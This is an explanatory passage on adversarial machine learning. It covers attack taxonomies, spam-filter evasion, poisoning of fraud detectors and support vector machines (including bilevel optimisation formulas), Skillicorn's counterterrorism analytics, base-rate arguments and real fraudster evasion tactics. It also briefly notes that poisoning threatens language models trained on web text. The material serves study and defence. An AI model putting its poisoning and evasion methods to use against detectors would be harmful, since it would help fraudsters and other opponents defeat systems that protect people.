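# Adversarial knowledge discovery: learning from data that opponents manipulate

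## How learning systems depend on data that opponents can touch

Adversarial knowledge discovery means building models from data when some of the people it describes want the models to fail. The computer scientist David Skillicorn named the idea in work on counterterrorism, policing and fraud. A larger body of research, called adversarial machine learning, studies the same problem in spam filters, network intrusion detectors, face and fingerprint recognition and, more recently, language models. In all of these areas, a learning system takes its rules from records, and people with a reason to mislead it can write or alter some of those records. An opponent here is a person or group who manipulates data so that a learning system serves their interest instead of its operator's.

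### A fraud detector and its data

A bank that wants to stop fraudulent card payments might hold a few million records of past payments. Each record lists measurable properties of one payment, called features, such as the amount, the hour, the country, the kind of shop and the time since the card's last use. Each record also has a label, "fraudulent" or "legitimate", which the bank assigned once it knew whether the customer had disputed the charge. A learning algorithm uses the labelled records to produce a classifier, a function that takes the features of a new payment and returns a label. The training data are the records the algorithm uses to fit the classifier, including any that the bank collects later for retraining. The bank holds back other labelled records, called test data, to count the classifier's errors. These errors are either false negatives, which let fraudulent payments through,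 or false positives, which block honest customers.

In the common form of training that Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, describe, the algorithm searches a family of candidate classifiers for the one, f, with the smallest value of

Σ ℓ(y, f(x)) + λρ(f)

The sum has one term for each training record, where x is the record's features, y is its label, and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer. ρ(f) measures how complicated the classifier is, and λ sets how heavily that complexity counts. Every record has equal weight, so a payment that a fraudster made only to get it into the bank's files counts as much as an honest customer's.

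Before deploying the classifier, the bank estimates its error rate, usually by k-fold cross-validation. It divides its labelled records into, say, ten parts, trains on nine, counts the errors on the tenth, repeats this until every part has served once as the test, and averages the results. Because cross-validation only reshuffles records the bank already has, the average is a good forecast only if future payments follow the same distribution as those records. This is called the stationarity assumption. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2014) splits it into two equalities. The share of each label, p(Y), must be the same in operation as in the design records, and so must the distribution of features within each label, p(X|Y). For the bank, p(Y) gives the proportion of payments that are fraudulent, and p(X|Y) describes what fraudulent and legitimate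 payments look like.

Ordinary change also breaks the assumption, since spending shifts with seasons and prices. Opponents are a separate case because they react to the classifier, as when fraudsters change their payments after a bank installs a detector. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) explain in *Adversarial Classification* that methods for drifting data let the distribution change with time, but not as a function of the classifier.

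Opponents can manipulate the bank's data at two points. In evasion, they leave the classifier unchanged and adapt their payments to get past it. If it rejects large night-time purchases of electronics, they buy gift cards at noon. In poisoning, they manipulate the training data. They might make hundreds of small payments on stolen cards whose owners never check their statements, so that the bank records the payments as legitimate and the next retraining makes the classifier more likely to accept similar ones. Because poisoning changes the classifier itself, it can also cause errors on payments that the opponents had nothing to do with.

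### Describing an attack

The standard taxonomy comes from Barreno and colleagues, who published a first version in 2006. It sorts attacks along three axes, the first of which is influence. A causative attack uses control over training data, while an exploratory attack does not affect training. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, equate the two with poisoning and evasion, the names now in common use. The match is slightly loose, because a causative attacker may also alter the data the system receives in operation, and exploratory attacks include probing a system only to learn about it.

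The second axis is the security violation. In an integrity violation, the system accepts harmful records as legitimate. In an availability violation, it makes so many errors, including errors on legitimate records, that it becomes unusable. For example, a bank will switch off a detector that turns away one honest customer in five. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) added privacy violations, in which the opponent extracts confidential information from the system's answers. The third axis, specificity, ranges from targeted attacks, meant to cause errors on a few chosen inputs, to indiscriminate attacks, meant to cause errors on many.

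In a hypothetical example from Barreno and colleagues, a spammer carries out a targeted, causative attack on integrity. He plans to send the line "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" Some weeks earlier, he sends harmless mail containing "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that counts single words cannot tell the two apart, so if it retrains on the harmless version as legitimate mail before the campaign starts, the advertisement gets through. The attack fails if the filter retrains too late, or if the advertisement needs a word such as "Viagra" that the filter already treats as a strong sign of spam.

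Leaving privacy aside, each of the three axes has two values, which gives eight classes of attack. Some are more common than others. Barreno and colleagues found few exploratory attacks on the availability of a learning component. They guess that an attacker who wants to shut down a service but has no control over its training can find easier ways to do it.

To simulate an attack, a designer needs more than its class. Biggio and colleagues therefore work with an adversary model, a stated set of assumptions about an opponent's goal, knowledge and capability. The goal combines a violation and a specificity with some quantity that the opponent tries to maximise, for instance the share of fraudulent payments that the classifier accepts. Knowledge has five components:

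- the training data
- the features
- the learning algorithm and the kind of classifier it produces
- the parameters of the trained classifier
- feedback, meaning the classifier's answers to records that the opponent submits

Anyone with a card gets feedback from the bank, since each payment either goes through or does not.

Capability covers which data the opponent can reach (training data, operational data or both), how far they can shift the proportions of the labels, how many records they control under each label, and which features they can alter and by how much. The poisoning rate, the share of the training data that the opponent controls, is central to poisoning attacks. Limits on features matter just as much. A fraudster can freely choose the hour of a purchase, but can't reduce the amount to almost nothing and still make money. The designer also assumes that the opponent acts rationally,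 uses these assumptions to work out the best available attack, and builds training and test sets that contain it.

Analysts must judge how much knowledge to assume the opponent has. Barreno and colleagues assume that the opponent knows the learning algorithm and often something about the training data, and they would rather overestimate this knowledge than underestimate it. Assuming perfect knowledge gives the worst case. Biggio and Roli doubt that "zero-knowledge" attacks really involve no knowledge, because someone attacking a network that classifies pictures of animals knows that it was trained on pictures of animals and that its features are pixels.

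Two poisoning attacks show how the schemes work together. Huang and colleagues describe one against SpamBayes, a filter that scores each word by how often it has occurred in spam and in legitimate mail, then combines the scores to classify the whole message. The opponent sends messages that contain an entire dictionary. Training on these messages as spam raises the spam score of every word in the dictionary, and the filter starts to block legitimate mail. A user who loses enough mail this way turns the filter off, which lets the advertisements through. *Pattern Recognition Systems under Attack* (Roli, Biggio and Fumera, 2013) describes the other attack, against a face verification system that keeps an averaged image of each user as a template and updates it with new images that resemble it closely enough. The opponent claims the victim's identity and holds a sequence of printed faces up to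 the camera. These gradually replace the template until the system accepts the opponent's own face without a print.

| | Dictionary attack on SpamBayes | Template attack on face verification |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | Causative (poisoning) | Causative (poisoning) |
| Violation | Availability | Integrity |
| Specificity | Indiscriminate: any legitimate mail | Targeted: one user's account |
| Goal | Get as much legitimate mail as possible filtered out | Get in undisguised after as few printed faces as possible |
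| Knowledge | As little as the victim's language | The algorithm, features and thresholds, plus a photograph of the victim, perhaps from a social network |
| Capability | Adds messages to the spam in the training data; no control over legitimate mail | Submits images that enter the victim's template |

The categories in the table can overlap in practice. As the template drifts towards the opponent's face, the system also begins to reject the victim, so an attack on integrity harms availability too. Roli and colleagues treat this as a side effect, which a system can reduce by storing several templates for each user.

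### From learning theory to spam filters

The oldest strand of this work is mathematical. In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant defined what is now called probably approximately correct learning, in which an algorithm must, with high probability, find a rule that is nearly always right, whatever distribution the examples follow. A year later he allowed some of the examples to be wrong in any way. *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, by Kearns and Li, studies this second model. An adversary supplies each example with a fixed probability, and it has unlimited computing power and knows the right answer, the distribution and the learner's internal state. Kearns and Li proved limits on the rate of such errors that any algorithm can tolerate. They used the adversary to reason about the worst case, however, and their practical examples were a faulty teacher and unreliable transmission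 equipment rather than fraud. Theorists still study related models, for example in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025).

Spam filtering brought learning systems up against real opponents. Filters based on naive Bayes, a method that adds up the evidence from each word as if words occurred independently, worked well at first, but spammers then learned to insert innocent words and break up suspicious ones with punctuation. Dalvi and colleagues modelled the contest as a game in which the spammer incurs a cost for each change to a message and gains from each message that gets through. The spammer looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that brings a message below the filter's threshold, and makes them only if they cost less than the gain. The filter's best response is to estimate, for each innocent-looking message, the probability that a spammer produced it by altering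 another message.

They tested both moves on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. On unaltered mail, the ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages. When the simulated spammer could add up to twenty words to each, it missed all 481. The filter that took the spammer's strategy into account missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. Much of this recovery depended on the experiment's assumptions. Each side knew the other's costs and methods, and the spammer did not suspect that the filter had adapted. The training data were also clean, so the experiment covers only evasion. The contest did not settle over further rounds. Words the spammer had used as camouflage became signs of spam after retraining, so the spammer dropped them, and they became useful camouflage again.

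Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, objected to the assumption of perfect knowledge. Their spammer knows only some likely words and learns the rest by sending test messages to an account behind the filter and seeing which ones arrive. He starts with a message that passes and counts its differences from the advertisement he wants to send as changes to that advertisement. He then tries undoing one change at a time or replacing two changes with one, and keeps each alteration that still passes. Lowd and Meek proved that against a linear filter, which adds up a weight for each word, this procedure makes at most twice the minimum number of changes. Against filters trained on 500,000 hand-labelled Hotmail messages, the typical result was within 17 per cent of the minimum and the worst was 50 per cent above it.

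The procedure required many test messages, with medians from about 9,000 to 261,000 depending on the filter and the word list. Lowd and Meek had designed it to simplify their proofs, however, and expected that a spammer with some knowledge of the field would need far fewer. In 16 per cent of runs against one filter and 28 per cent against the other, the search never found the pair of messages it needed to start. Lowd and Meek also left open whether knowledge gained this way would remain useful if the filter was frequently retrained. Their model applies to the bank with little change, since a fraudster who gives up certain purchases is less likely to be caught but makes less money.

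The subject gained a much larger audience through work on deep neural networks. In 2014 Szegedy and colleagues reported that changes too small for a person to see could make these networks misread images, and Biggio and Roli counted more than 150 papers from this line of work in a two-year span. They complain that many of these papers date the field from 2014 and repeat discoveries that researchers on spam and biometrics had already made. The older problem of manipulated training data has since grown in scale, because developers train language models on text from the web, where anyone can publish.

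### Reacting to attacks and simulating them

Designers of filters have mostly learned about attacks after they happen. A spammer writes "che4p" for "cheap", the designer retrains the filter on the new messages so that it treats "che4p" as a sign of spam, and the spammer then tries something else. Roli and colleagues call this cycle a reactive arms race, and their main example is image spam.

Around 2005 spammers began to put their text into attached pictures, where filters that analysed text could not find it, and the volume of image spam became enormous in 2006 and 2007. Designers responded with signatures of known spam pictures and with optical character recognition, which extracts text from images for ordinary filters to judge. Spammers then added random noise to their pictures, which defeated the signatures by making every copy different and also defeated the character recognition. Biggio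 and Roli note that the results looked much like the distorted letters that websites use to keep out automated visitors. Designers next trained classifiers on visual features of the images. Image spam declined after that, but nobody can say with confidence that these classifiers were the reason. Roli and colleagues acknowledge that the pictures may simply have taken too much time to generate and too much bandwidth to send.

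In a proactive arms race, the designer tries to anticipate attacks before the system goes into use. She writes down an adversary model, simulates the attack that follows from it, measures the damage, adds a countermeasure if the damage is serious, and then repeats the process on the new design. Biggio and colleagues expect this to slow the reactive cycle, because an opponent needs more time, skill and money to find the next weakness. They base this on engineering practice and claim only that it delays attacks, not that it makes the system immune. Roli and colleagues concede that the simulation leaves out whatever the designer does not know about the opponent, and image spam suggests how much that can be. A designer who had simulated every plausible change of wording would have had a stronger text filter in 2005, but it would still have missed spam sent as pictures.

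## Modelling people who do not want to be modelled

In *Tips for Adversarial Analytics*, an undated guide for analysts new to the field, Skillicorn calls a setting adversarial when the interests of the people who build a model do not align with those of some of the people it describes. He starts from the people in the data, whereas researchers who study attacks on spam filters usually start from a learning algorithm and look for ways to break it. His examples include border control and money laundering, and he has worked on such problems with police forces and government departments in several countries.

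The definition covers lawful behaviour too. Skillicorn includes customer relationship management, in which companies use customer records to decide how to treat each customer. A company wants to estimate accurately how much profit a customer will bring, but customers get better treatment if the estimate is too high, so they have a reason to inflate it. For example, someone who travels twice a year might let a hotel chain believe that she travels every week. Differential pricing, where a seller sets the price by what it thinks a customer can afford, gives the same person a reason to look poor.

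An analyst may need to find rare opponents in data such as a bank's payments. In other cases, almost all the records come from opponents, as with messages intercepted from a known gang, and the analyst wants to learn how the group works and who leads it. Conventional techniques can handle the gang's messages, but Skillicorn (2009), in *Adversarial Knowledge Discovery*, says that nobody knows a good algorithm for finding rare opponents. Both kinds of analysis produce leads for investigators, not proof of a crime. The models also need constant revision because ordinary behaviour drifts and opponents change theirs rapidly, so Skillicorn calls for methods that adapt to both.

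### Four ways to respond

Skillicorn lists four things that opponents can do once they know about the analysis.

They can avoid data collection. Leaders of a criminal group who never use phones or email leave investigators no messages to intercept.

People who do not want to be modelled can corrupt the data collection, most easily when it is obvious that data is being collected. Cameras in a shopping street record everyone who walks past, but people in hoods are hard to tell apart. Skillicorn writes that several experiments have found the results of surveillance underwhelming, but he does not name them. He accepts that surveillance sometimes helps after an incident.

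Opponents can subvert the analysis with records that look usable but mislead. A driver with an altered number plate puts one false value into a record, and someone who uses a stolen identity puts in many at once. Opponents can also make their records so ordinary that an algorithm that groups similar records puts them with everyone else's. Or they can poison the model by creating unusual records, which are more likely to end up in future training data. Skillicorn warns that one carefully chosen record can move the boundary of some classifiers a long way in a direction the opponent can predict. He and J. G. Dutrisac studied this problem in experiments.

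Finally, they can cast doubt on the results. Members of a smuggling ring might drive a suspicious route several times with nothing in the car. If every search finds nothing, the officers learn to ignore the alarm. The effect resembles that of the dictionary attack on SpamBayes, which leads the user to switch the filter off, but the smugglers do not need to change the model.

Corrupting the collection and subverting the analysis are hard to separate, since a hood and a false beard both help a person avoid being recognised. The list is still wider than the standard taxonomy of attacks on learning systems, which mostly covers the analysis itself and includes little on people who stay out of the data or try to influence those who read the results. Skillicorn also warns about insiders who can alter the detection process. He thinks they can be very effective and that organisations usually dismiss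 the risk as far-fetched.

### Why the best fit is the wrong aim

Learning algorithms normally look for the model that fits the available data best. Skillicorn (2012) argues in *Knowledge Discovery in Adversarial Settings* that this fails against opponents because analysts cannot trust all of the data and because the resulting model is too predictable.

The first reason is that the bank's algorithm gives planted records the same weight as honest ones. Accidental errors tend to skew the results in different directions and partly cancel out in a large file, but an opponent can make all the planted records skew the results in the same direction.

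Predictability would remain a problem even if nobody had falsified the records. Many kinds of classifier have exactly one best fit to a given set of records, so an opponent who knows the algorithm and has similar records can compute nearly the same classifier and test payments against the copy. Kegelmeyer's *Adversarial Issues in Machine Learning* describes this danger from the standpoint of Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre. He writes that opponents can duplicate a publicly deployed model and then look for its weaknesses in private.

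Opponents who cannot make a copy can probe the real system. *On the Efficacy of Data Mining for Security Applications* (Senator, 2009) discusses a scheme called Carnival Booth, aimed at airport screening. Suppose that staff can search 8 per cent of passengers, and choose 2 per cent at random and 6 per cent because they match a profile. A terrorist group sends its members on flights carrying nothing suspicious and notes which of them are searched. A member who never matches the profile has only a 2 per cent chance of being searched, compared with 8 per cent if all searches were random. In this example the profile makes the airport less safe against a group that has time to test it.

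Senator takes the scheme seriously but thinks it is harder for the group to carry out than the calculation allows for. The group needs several recruits for each place on the attack team, and any of them may behave oddly on a trial flight and prompt an investigation. The airport can also change its profile as often as the group probes it. Senator gives no test results to support these arguments, though the last is close to what Skillicorn recommends.

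### Ranking, chains and moving thresholds

Where opponents are rare, Skillicorn prefers a predictor that ranks records by how normal they are over a classifier that labels them normal or hostile. He assumes that frequent records in such data are normal. The analyst chooses the cutoff after seeing where the records thin out in the ranking. This method needs no examples of past crimes. Relying on such examples would keep analysts a step behind their opponents, as in the reactive arms race over spam.

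Skillicorn himself points out that ranking is weak against opponents who deliberately stay close to normal records, some of them in the gaps between clusters of normal records, where few algorithms work well. In *A Framework for Analyst Focus from Computed Significance*, Skillicorn (2010) tries to deal with this by dividing new records into five kinds. A record is normal if it falls inside an existing cluster, anomalous if it falls just outside one, interesting if it lies between clusters, novel if it lies beyond all of them, and random if it is so far away that it has no bearing on the problem.

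Skillicorn argues that the interesting records deserve the most attention, because they suggest a gap in the model. If a bank's accounts fall into clusters for households and for shops, an account halfway between the two may belong to a kind of customer that the bank has not recognised, perhaps one that launders money. A search for extreme outliers would miss it. Novel records cause a different problem. They usually lie far from the boundary between the classes, so an ordinary classifier labels them with high confidence even though nothing in the training data resembles them. Skillicorn suggests adding a second model that only checks whether a new record resembles the training data. He illustrates the five kinds of record with a small drawn example, which makes the distinction clear but does not show how often opponents fall into the middle category.

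An analyst can use a chain of predictors instead of a single, all-purpose detector. In training, the analyst tunes the first predictor to flag every known opponent, even if it wrongly flags many other people too. The analyst then removes everyone it classifies as normal and trains the second predictor in the same way on those who remain. Each stage has less data to handle, so later stages can use methods that need more time and resources, and the last stage can be a human being.

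Randomising a threshold makes it harder to predict. Many countries require banks to report cash transactions of $10,000 or more, so anyone who knows the figure can stay just below it. If the authorities changed the figure every day, people moving cash could never be sure of escaping a report, and could learn little about next week from a test that succeeded this week. But *Displacing big data* (Hutchings, Pastrana and Clayton, 2019) cites work on intrusion detectors, some of it by Pastrana, which found that an opponent who can interact with a randomised scheme for long enough can infer its pattern. Banks would also have to tell each new limit to every clerk who applies it, and insiders could sell that information.

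Skillicorn adds that ensembles, which combine the answers of many models, are almost always preferable to a single model because a planted record has to influence many models at once. He gives no measurements in the guide.

### Traces that concealment leaves

Skillicorn also thinks that trying to hide can give opponents away. People do badly when they deliberately attempt what they normally do without thinking. Most of us slide a key into a lock smoothly until we concentrate on it. He calls the resulting signal purpose tremor and advises analysts to look for it in data that people produce largely unconsciously, above all language and social networks.

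Someone who wants an ordinary-looking social media account as cover has to decide how many friends to have, and what kind. Ordinary people never plan this, because they add friends one at a time for their own reasons. An opponent who plans it may overdo it, for example by posting only harmless remarks, so that the account stands out for its blandness. Ordinary writing is similarly hard to fake, because word choice reflects mood, personality and attempts to deceive in ways that writers barely control.

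The argument for networks is partly mathematical. Each link is one person's choice, but the shape of the whole network depends on nearly all the links, so an opponent who controls only a few cannot easily predict the overall shape. Skillicorn's 2010 paper describes a method that places people in a geometric space, where the distance between two people reflects their similarity across the whole network. If two people with no recorded contact end up close together, the data may be missing a link, or the two may be hiding one. Criminal networks also contain unusually few triangles, or sets of three people who all know one another. Skillicorn presumes this is because criminals guard their contacts as a form of power. The people who run a group have to talk to each other more than its foot soldiers do, so an unusually dense patch of triangles can point to the leaders.

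The September 11 hijackers left traces that linked them to one another. *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (Jonas and Harper, 2006) lists shared flats, post boxes and phone numbers. One hijacker bought his ticket using the frequent flyer number, credit card and address of another, Mohamed Atta. The case supports the idea that people who plan together leave links, but it is less informative about deliberate concealment, because the hijackers took no significant steps to hide their identities. Two had driving licences and bank accounts in their real names.

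Skillicorn's guide reports no data and relies throughout on his judgement as a practitioner. His 2012 chapter cites published studies for some of the advice, including work by Newman, Pennebaker and colleagues on predicting deception from linguistic style, by Fong, Roussinov and Skillicorn on detecting word substitutions, and by Senator on multi-stage classification. The guide gives no experimental evidence for its points about purpose tremor, excessive blandness or changing the cash limit daily.

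Even a sound study of how liars write does not show whether a liar who had read it would write the same way. The argument about language also depends on opponents writing their own messages, which is less certain now that software can draft them. Skillicorn does not claim that any kind of data is immune to manipulation. The table of contents of his book, *Knowledge Discovery for Counterterrorism and Law Enforcement*, has a heading on opportunities for concealment under prediction, clustering, and the analysis of relationships and mental states.

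### The base-rate objection

The best-known criticism of this kind of modelling is that even a very accurate detector is useless if the people it looks for are rare enough, whether or not those people are clever. Suppose that 100 opponents live among 10 million people, and that a detector catches 99 per cent of opponents and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. It will find 99 of the opponents, but it will also flag about 100,000 innocent people.

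More generally, let p be the share of opponents in the population, t the share of opponents that the detector flags, and f the share of other people that it flags. The chance that a flagged person is an opponent is

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

With a base rate p of 0.00001, a detection rate t of 0.99 and a false-alarm rate f of 0.01, the chance that an alarm is correct is about one in a thousand. Raising t to 1 would hardly change this, but cutting f to 0.001 would make it almost ten times higher, so a designer who wants to answer the objection has to reduce false alarms.

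Jonas and Harper repeat a calculation of this kind by the law professor Jeffrey Rosen, in which a 99 per cent accurate search for the 19 hijackers among nearly 300 million Americans produces about three million suspects. Schneier (2006), in *Data Mining for Terrorists*, counts events instead of people. He assumes a trillion phone calls, purchases and other events a year, ten of which belong to terrorist plots. If a detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of all events, the police face a billion false alarms for each plot, or 27 million a day. Counting events inflates the total, since many alarms would concern the same person and an investigator could clear them together. But even with one error in a million events, Schneier gets about 2,750 false alarms a day.

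Schneier calls credit card fraud detection one of data mining's successes, because thieves misuse about 1 per cent of cards each year and a false alarm requires only a phone call to the cardholder. A terrorism investigation is a far greater burden on the police and the person under suspicion. Reason (2009) reported that a committee whose members included Seattle's police chief and a former president of MIT also rejected the idea that software could automatically pick out terrorists' digital tracks.

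Jonas and Harper's second argument is harder to answer with arithmetic. Card companies build their models from many thousands of known frauds a year, while major terrorist attacks happen once or twice every few years and differ from one another. Without a pattern to look for, analysts can only search for unusual behaviour, which terrorists can defeat by behaving as normally as possible.

Skillicorn's chain of predictors is one reply to the first argument. Suppose the chain has three stages, each of which keeps 99 per cent of opponents and 10 per cent of everyone else. Any one stage is worse than the single detector, because it keeps ten times as many innocent people. Together, the three stages keep 0.99³ of the opponents, or about 97 out of 100, and 0.1³ of the others, or about 10,000. That leaves roughly 100 innocent people for each opponent instead of 1,000. The list is still long, but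 a further stage or a team of investigators might manage it.

This multiplication works only if the stages make their errors independently. The second stage must be no more likely to keep an innocent person whom the first stage wrongly kept than any other innocent person. This is a strong assumption, because an aid worker who flies to war zones, sends cash abroad and takes calls at night will look odd in her travel, payment and phone records. The table shows how much the result depends on independence, using the same 100 opponents and 10 million people.

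| Design | Opponents left | Others left | Others per opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector (keeps 99% of opponents, 1% of others) | 99 | 100,000 | about 1,000 |
| Three stages with independent errors | 97 | 10,000 | about 100 |
| Three stages; the second and third each keep half of the innocent people who reach them | 97 | 250,000 | about 2,600 |
| Three stages that all make the same errors | 99 | 1,000,000 | about 10,000 |

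A chain whose stages make strongly related errors is therefore worse than the single detector it was meant to improve on. Designers can make the errors less related by giving each stage a different kind of data, but they have to measure whether this worked.

An opponent can also escape a chain by looking normal at just one stage, because a record discarded there never reaches the next. If concealment made each stage keep 80 per cent of opponents instead of 99, only about 51 of the 100 would remain after three stages. Jonas and Harper's second argument also applies. To check that a stage keeps 99 per cent of opponents, an analyst needs records of hundreds of known ones, which a bank has but a counterterrorism agency usually lacks.

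Senator makes the fullest published reply to the critics. He says that no serious designer would rely on a single stage. His example has 3,000 opponents among 300 million people. It begins with a high-risk group, 5 per cent of the population, whose members are ten times as likely as others to be opponents. Two independent stages follow, with accuracies of 99 and 99.9 per cent, and then link analysis, which traces the contacts of people already under suspicion. On these assumptions the system would detect almost all hostile groups of reasonable size, because once it flags one member, an investigator can follow links to the rest.

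Jensen, Rattigan and Blau (2003), in *Information Awareness*, had already complained that most technical critiques assumed an unrealistically simple system. According to Jensen's summary, they simulated a more realistic one and found that its accuracy and effect on privacy could be much better than the critics supposed. Simulating a hypothetical system can show that a design is possible, but not what the real error rates are or that they are independent.

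The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Senator concedes that predictive data mining is unlikely to be useful as the first step in screening a whole population. Jonas and Harper make an exception for data that investigators have already narrowed to a set with many real terrorists in it, and they favour following links from known suspects. They still disagree about whether patterns can help narrow the data. Senator points out that plots which differ as a whole still share components, such as raising money and recruiting people. He admits that most such activity is innocent, so only a combination of these components can justify a closer look.

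Jonas and Harper's one real case is open to both readings. After the September 11 attacks Hank Asher, who owned an information service called Seisint, searched his records for characteristics that he associated with terrorists, including ethnicity and religion. His list of 1,200 people included five of the hijackers. Jonas and Harper count this as a failure, because more than 99 per cent of the names were wrong even though Asher already knew who had carried out the attack and how. But one hijacker in 240 names is a far higher density than 19 in a country of nearly 300 million, and a good first stage is supposed to increase the density. The main difficulty is that Asher chose his criteria to suit an attack that had already happened. His search also singled out Muslims, a harm that a count of false alarms does not include.

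### How criminals adapt in practice

Skillicorn's account of opponents rests largely on experience that he does not document. Hutchings and colleagues supply some of the missing cases from their own research on cybercrime, and the clearest is the trade in fraudulently bought airline tickets. Offenders with stolen cards book shortly before departure, so the plane leaves before the seller can confirm the fraud. They used to buy one-way tickets, but when fraud detection systems began to flag these, they added return flights that nobody intended to take. As sellers got better at spotting stolen cards, offenders also moved on to hijacked loyalty accounts and travel agencies' booking logins.

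Others imitate the customer. Tutorials on criminal forums explain how to set a computer's language, clock and apparent location to match the cardholder's, and advise against typing at hours when the cardholder would be asleep. Hutchings and colleagues also cite an experiment in which researchers leaked the passwords of email accounts they controlled. When the leak included the supposed owner's location, some intruders connected from nearby addresses. A simpler trick is to order something unsuspicious, wait for the fraud check to finish, then ring the shop to change the order.

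Some offenders avoid the detector. One recommended targeting small travel agencies because they could not afford fraud detection, and some family-run firms have gone out of business after repeated frauds. Offenders are also interested in insiders, as Skillicorn warned. One post on a market for stolen data pointed out that a credit reporting agency was hiring data entry staff, and another offered money to anyone with access to a program that cheque-cashing shops used. The posts show intent, but they do not show whether anyone got the job or took the money.

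Spam filtering is the closest of these cases to deliberate poisoning. Mail providers retrain their filters on customers' votes about which messages are spam, so spammers submit false votes on their own messages. Providers use a second learning system to try to remove false votes before the main filter trains on the rest. Honest users can do similar damage. If a few report boarding passes or electricity bills as spam, the filter may start to block such mail for everybody, so providers have to exempt it by hand.

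Hutchings and colleagues drew these cases from many years of research and left some details vague to protect the firms involved. The cases show that offenders use these methods, but not how often they do so or how often they succeed. Hutchings and colleagues doubt that most offenders can learn enough about a detector, or run enough tests on it, to carry out the attacks researchers have demonstrated in laboratories. A business also knows far more about how its customers behave than an outsider can, which supports Skillicorn's point that opponents find normal behaviour hard to copy.

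Adapting can also hurt opponents. Senator argues that blocking a known method forces them to spend time and money on a new one, which may well fail at the first attempt. An article published by KDnuggets (2012) claims that the change in behaviour is often worth more than the detections, because the new behaviour is more complicated and easier to spot. Neither gives measurements, and the airline case shows that adapting can cost almost nothing, since a fraudster can book a return flight on a stolen card.

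Every new warning sign an operator adds also catches some honest customers. An airline could treat all last-minute bookings as suspicious, but it would then delay or turn away genuine travellers in a hurry. Hutchings and colleagues note that a company may make more money by letting some fraud through.

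## How inserted records move averages, boundaries and clusters

False votes on spam do damage when a mail provider trains its filter on them, and the amount of damage depends on how the learning algorithm combines records. This is easiest to follow in a model that the operator trains only once, because each retraining gives opponents another chance to interfere.

### Moving a fraud threshold

Suppose a bank gives every payment a score for how unusual it is. It has records of 100 fraudulent payments with an average score of 10, and 10,000 ordinary payments with an average of 0. It sets its threshold at 5, midway between the two averages, and blocks every payment that scores higher.

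Now suppose that an opponent gets ten more payments into the fraud file before the bank sets the threshold, each with a score of 60. To do this, they only have to make ten outrageous purchases on stolen cards and let the bank catch them. The fraud average becomes

(100 × 10 + 10 × 60) / 110 ≈ 14.5

The threshold is then about 7.3 instead of 5, and fraud that scores between the two gets through. If the scores of real fraud are spread evenly from 5 to 15, nearly a quarter of it will pass. The bank's labels are correct, since all ten payments really were fraudulent.

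In general, adding m records with value v to n records with average a moves the average by

m(v − a) / (n + m)

The shift depends on how many records the opponent adds and how far they are from the rest. Unless the bank limits the scores, the opponent can add fewer records by making them more extreme. A single payment with a score of about 470 would cause the same shift as ten with scores of 60.

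The effect also depends on the size of the class. The ten payments make up only 0.1 per cent of the bank's training data but 9 per cent of its fraud records. If the bank had filed the same ten payments as ordinary, the ordinary average would have risen by 0.06 and the threshold by 0.03. A low poisoning rate for the whole file can therefore hide a high rate in the rare class, which a fraud detector most needs to get right.

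A bank that used medians would fare much better. The median is the middle value when the records stand in order, and ten extra records at the top move the middle up by only five places. With fraud scores spread evenly from 5 to 15, the median rises from 10 to 10.5 and the threshold from 5 to 5.25, so about one fraud in forty passes. The result is the same whether the ten payments score 60 or six million. But the median still moves in the direction the opponent wants, and an opponent who supplies more than half of the fraud records can put it wherever they like. Robust estimators, which some defences use, extend the same idea to more complicated models.

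### Poisoning as two nested problems

The opponent's best move is obvious when there is one score and one average. With hundreds of features it is not, so researchers write the attack as one optimisation problem inside another:

choose P to maximise Σ ℓ(y, f_P(x)), summed over the records in V

where f_P is the f that minimises Σ ℓ(y, f(x)) + λρ(f), summed over the records in T and P

T is the clean training data, P is the set of poisoned records, and V is the validation data, a set of clean records on which the opponent measures the damage. Training on T and P together produces the classifier f_P. As in the formula for ordinary training, x and y are a record's features and label, ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer, and λρ(f) is the penalty for complexity. The opponent's capability limits P, for instance to at most m records with plausible values.

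The second line is the bank's ordinary training procedure, which the opponent can influence only through P. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) treats the two lines as a Stackelberg game, a model from economics in which a leader moves first and a follower makes the best reply. The opponent leads by choosing the poisoned records, and the learner follows by fitting a model to them. To choose the best records, the opponent has to work out which model the learner would fit for every possible choice.

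That takes a lot of computation, because each candidate for P requires a new round of training. There may also be far too many candidates to try. An opponent who can alter ten of 100 records has about 17 trillion sets of ten to choose from, before deciding how to alter them. Even when the learner's problem has a single lowest point that is easy to find, the opponent's problem usually has many separate peaks.

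A common shortcut is to start with some poisoned record and improve it step by step, using the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the record raises the validation loss fastest. The difficulty is that the record affects that loss only through the trained model. But training stops where the gradient of the learner's own loss is zero, and after a small change to the record, retraining must bring that gradient back to zero. This condition determines how the model responds:

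dw/dx = −H⁻¹ ∂g/∂x

Here w stands for the model's parameters and x for the features of the poisoned record. The vector g is the gradient of the training loss with respect to w, and the matrix H describes how g changes with w. In the fraud example, the formula gives 1/110, so raising one inserted score by 1 raises the fraud average by that amount and the threshold by half as much.

The opponent moves the record a little, retrains the model, recalculates the gradient and repeats these steps until the gains become negligible. The record ends up at a point that no small change can improve, though a much better one may exist elsewhere. A successful attack therefore proves that the learner is vulnerable, but a learner that withstands the attack may still be vulnerable to a record placed elsewhere.

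### One image among a hundred

In 2012 Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, applied this method to one of the most widely used classifiers of the time. A support vector machine places a boundary between two classes and tries to keep a wide margin on either side of it. Its penalty for a record is

max(0, 1 − y f(x))

where y is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and f(x) is positive on one side of the boundary and negative on the other. A record well inside its own class's territory has a penalty of zero, and deleting it would leave the boundary where it was. Only the remaining records, called support vectors, determine the result:

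f(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ K(xᵢ, x) + b

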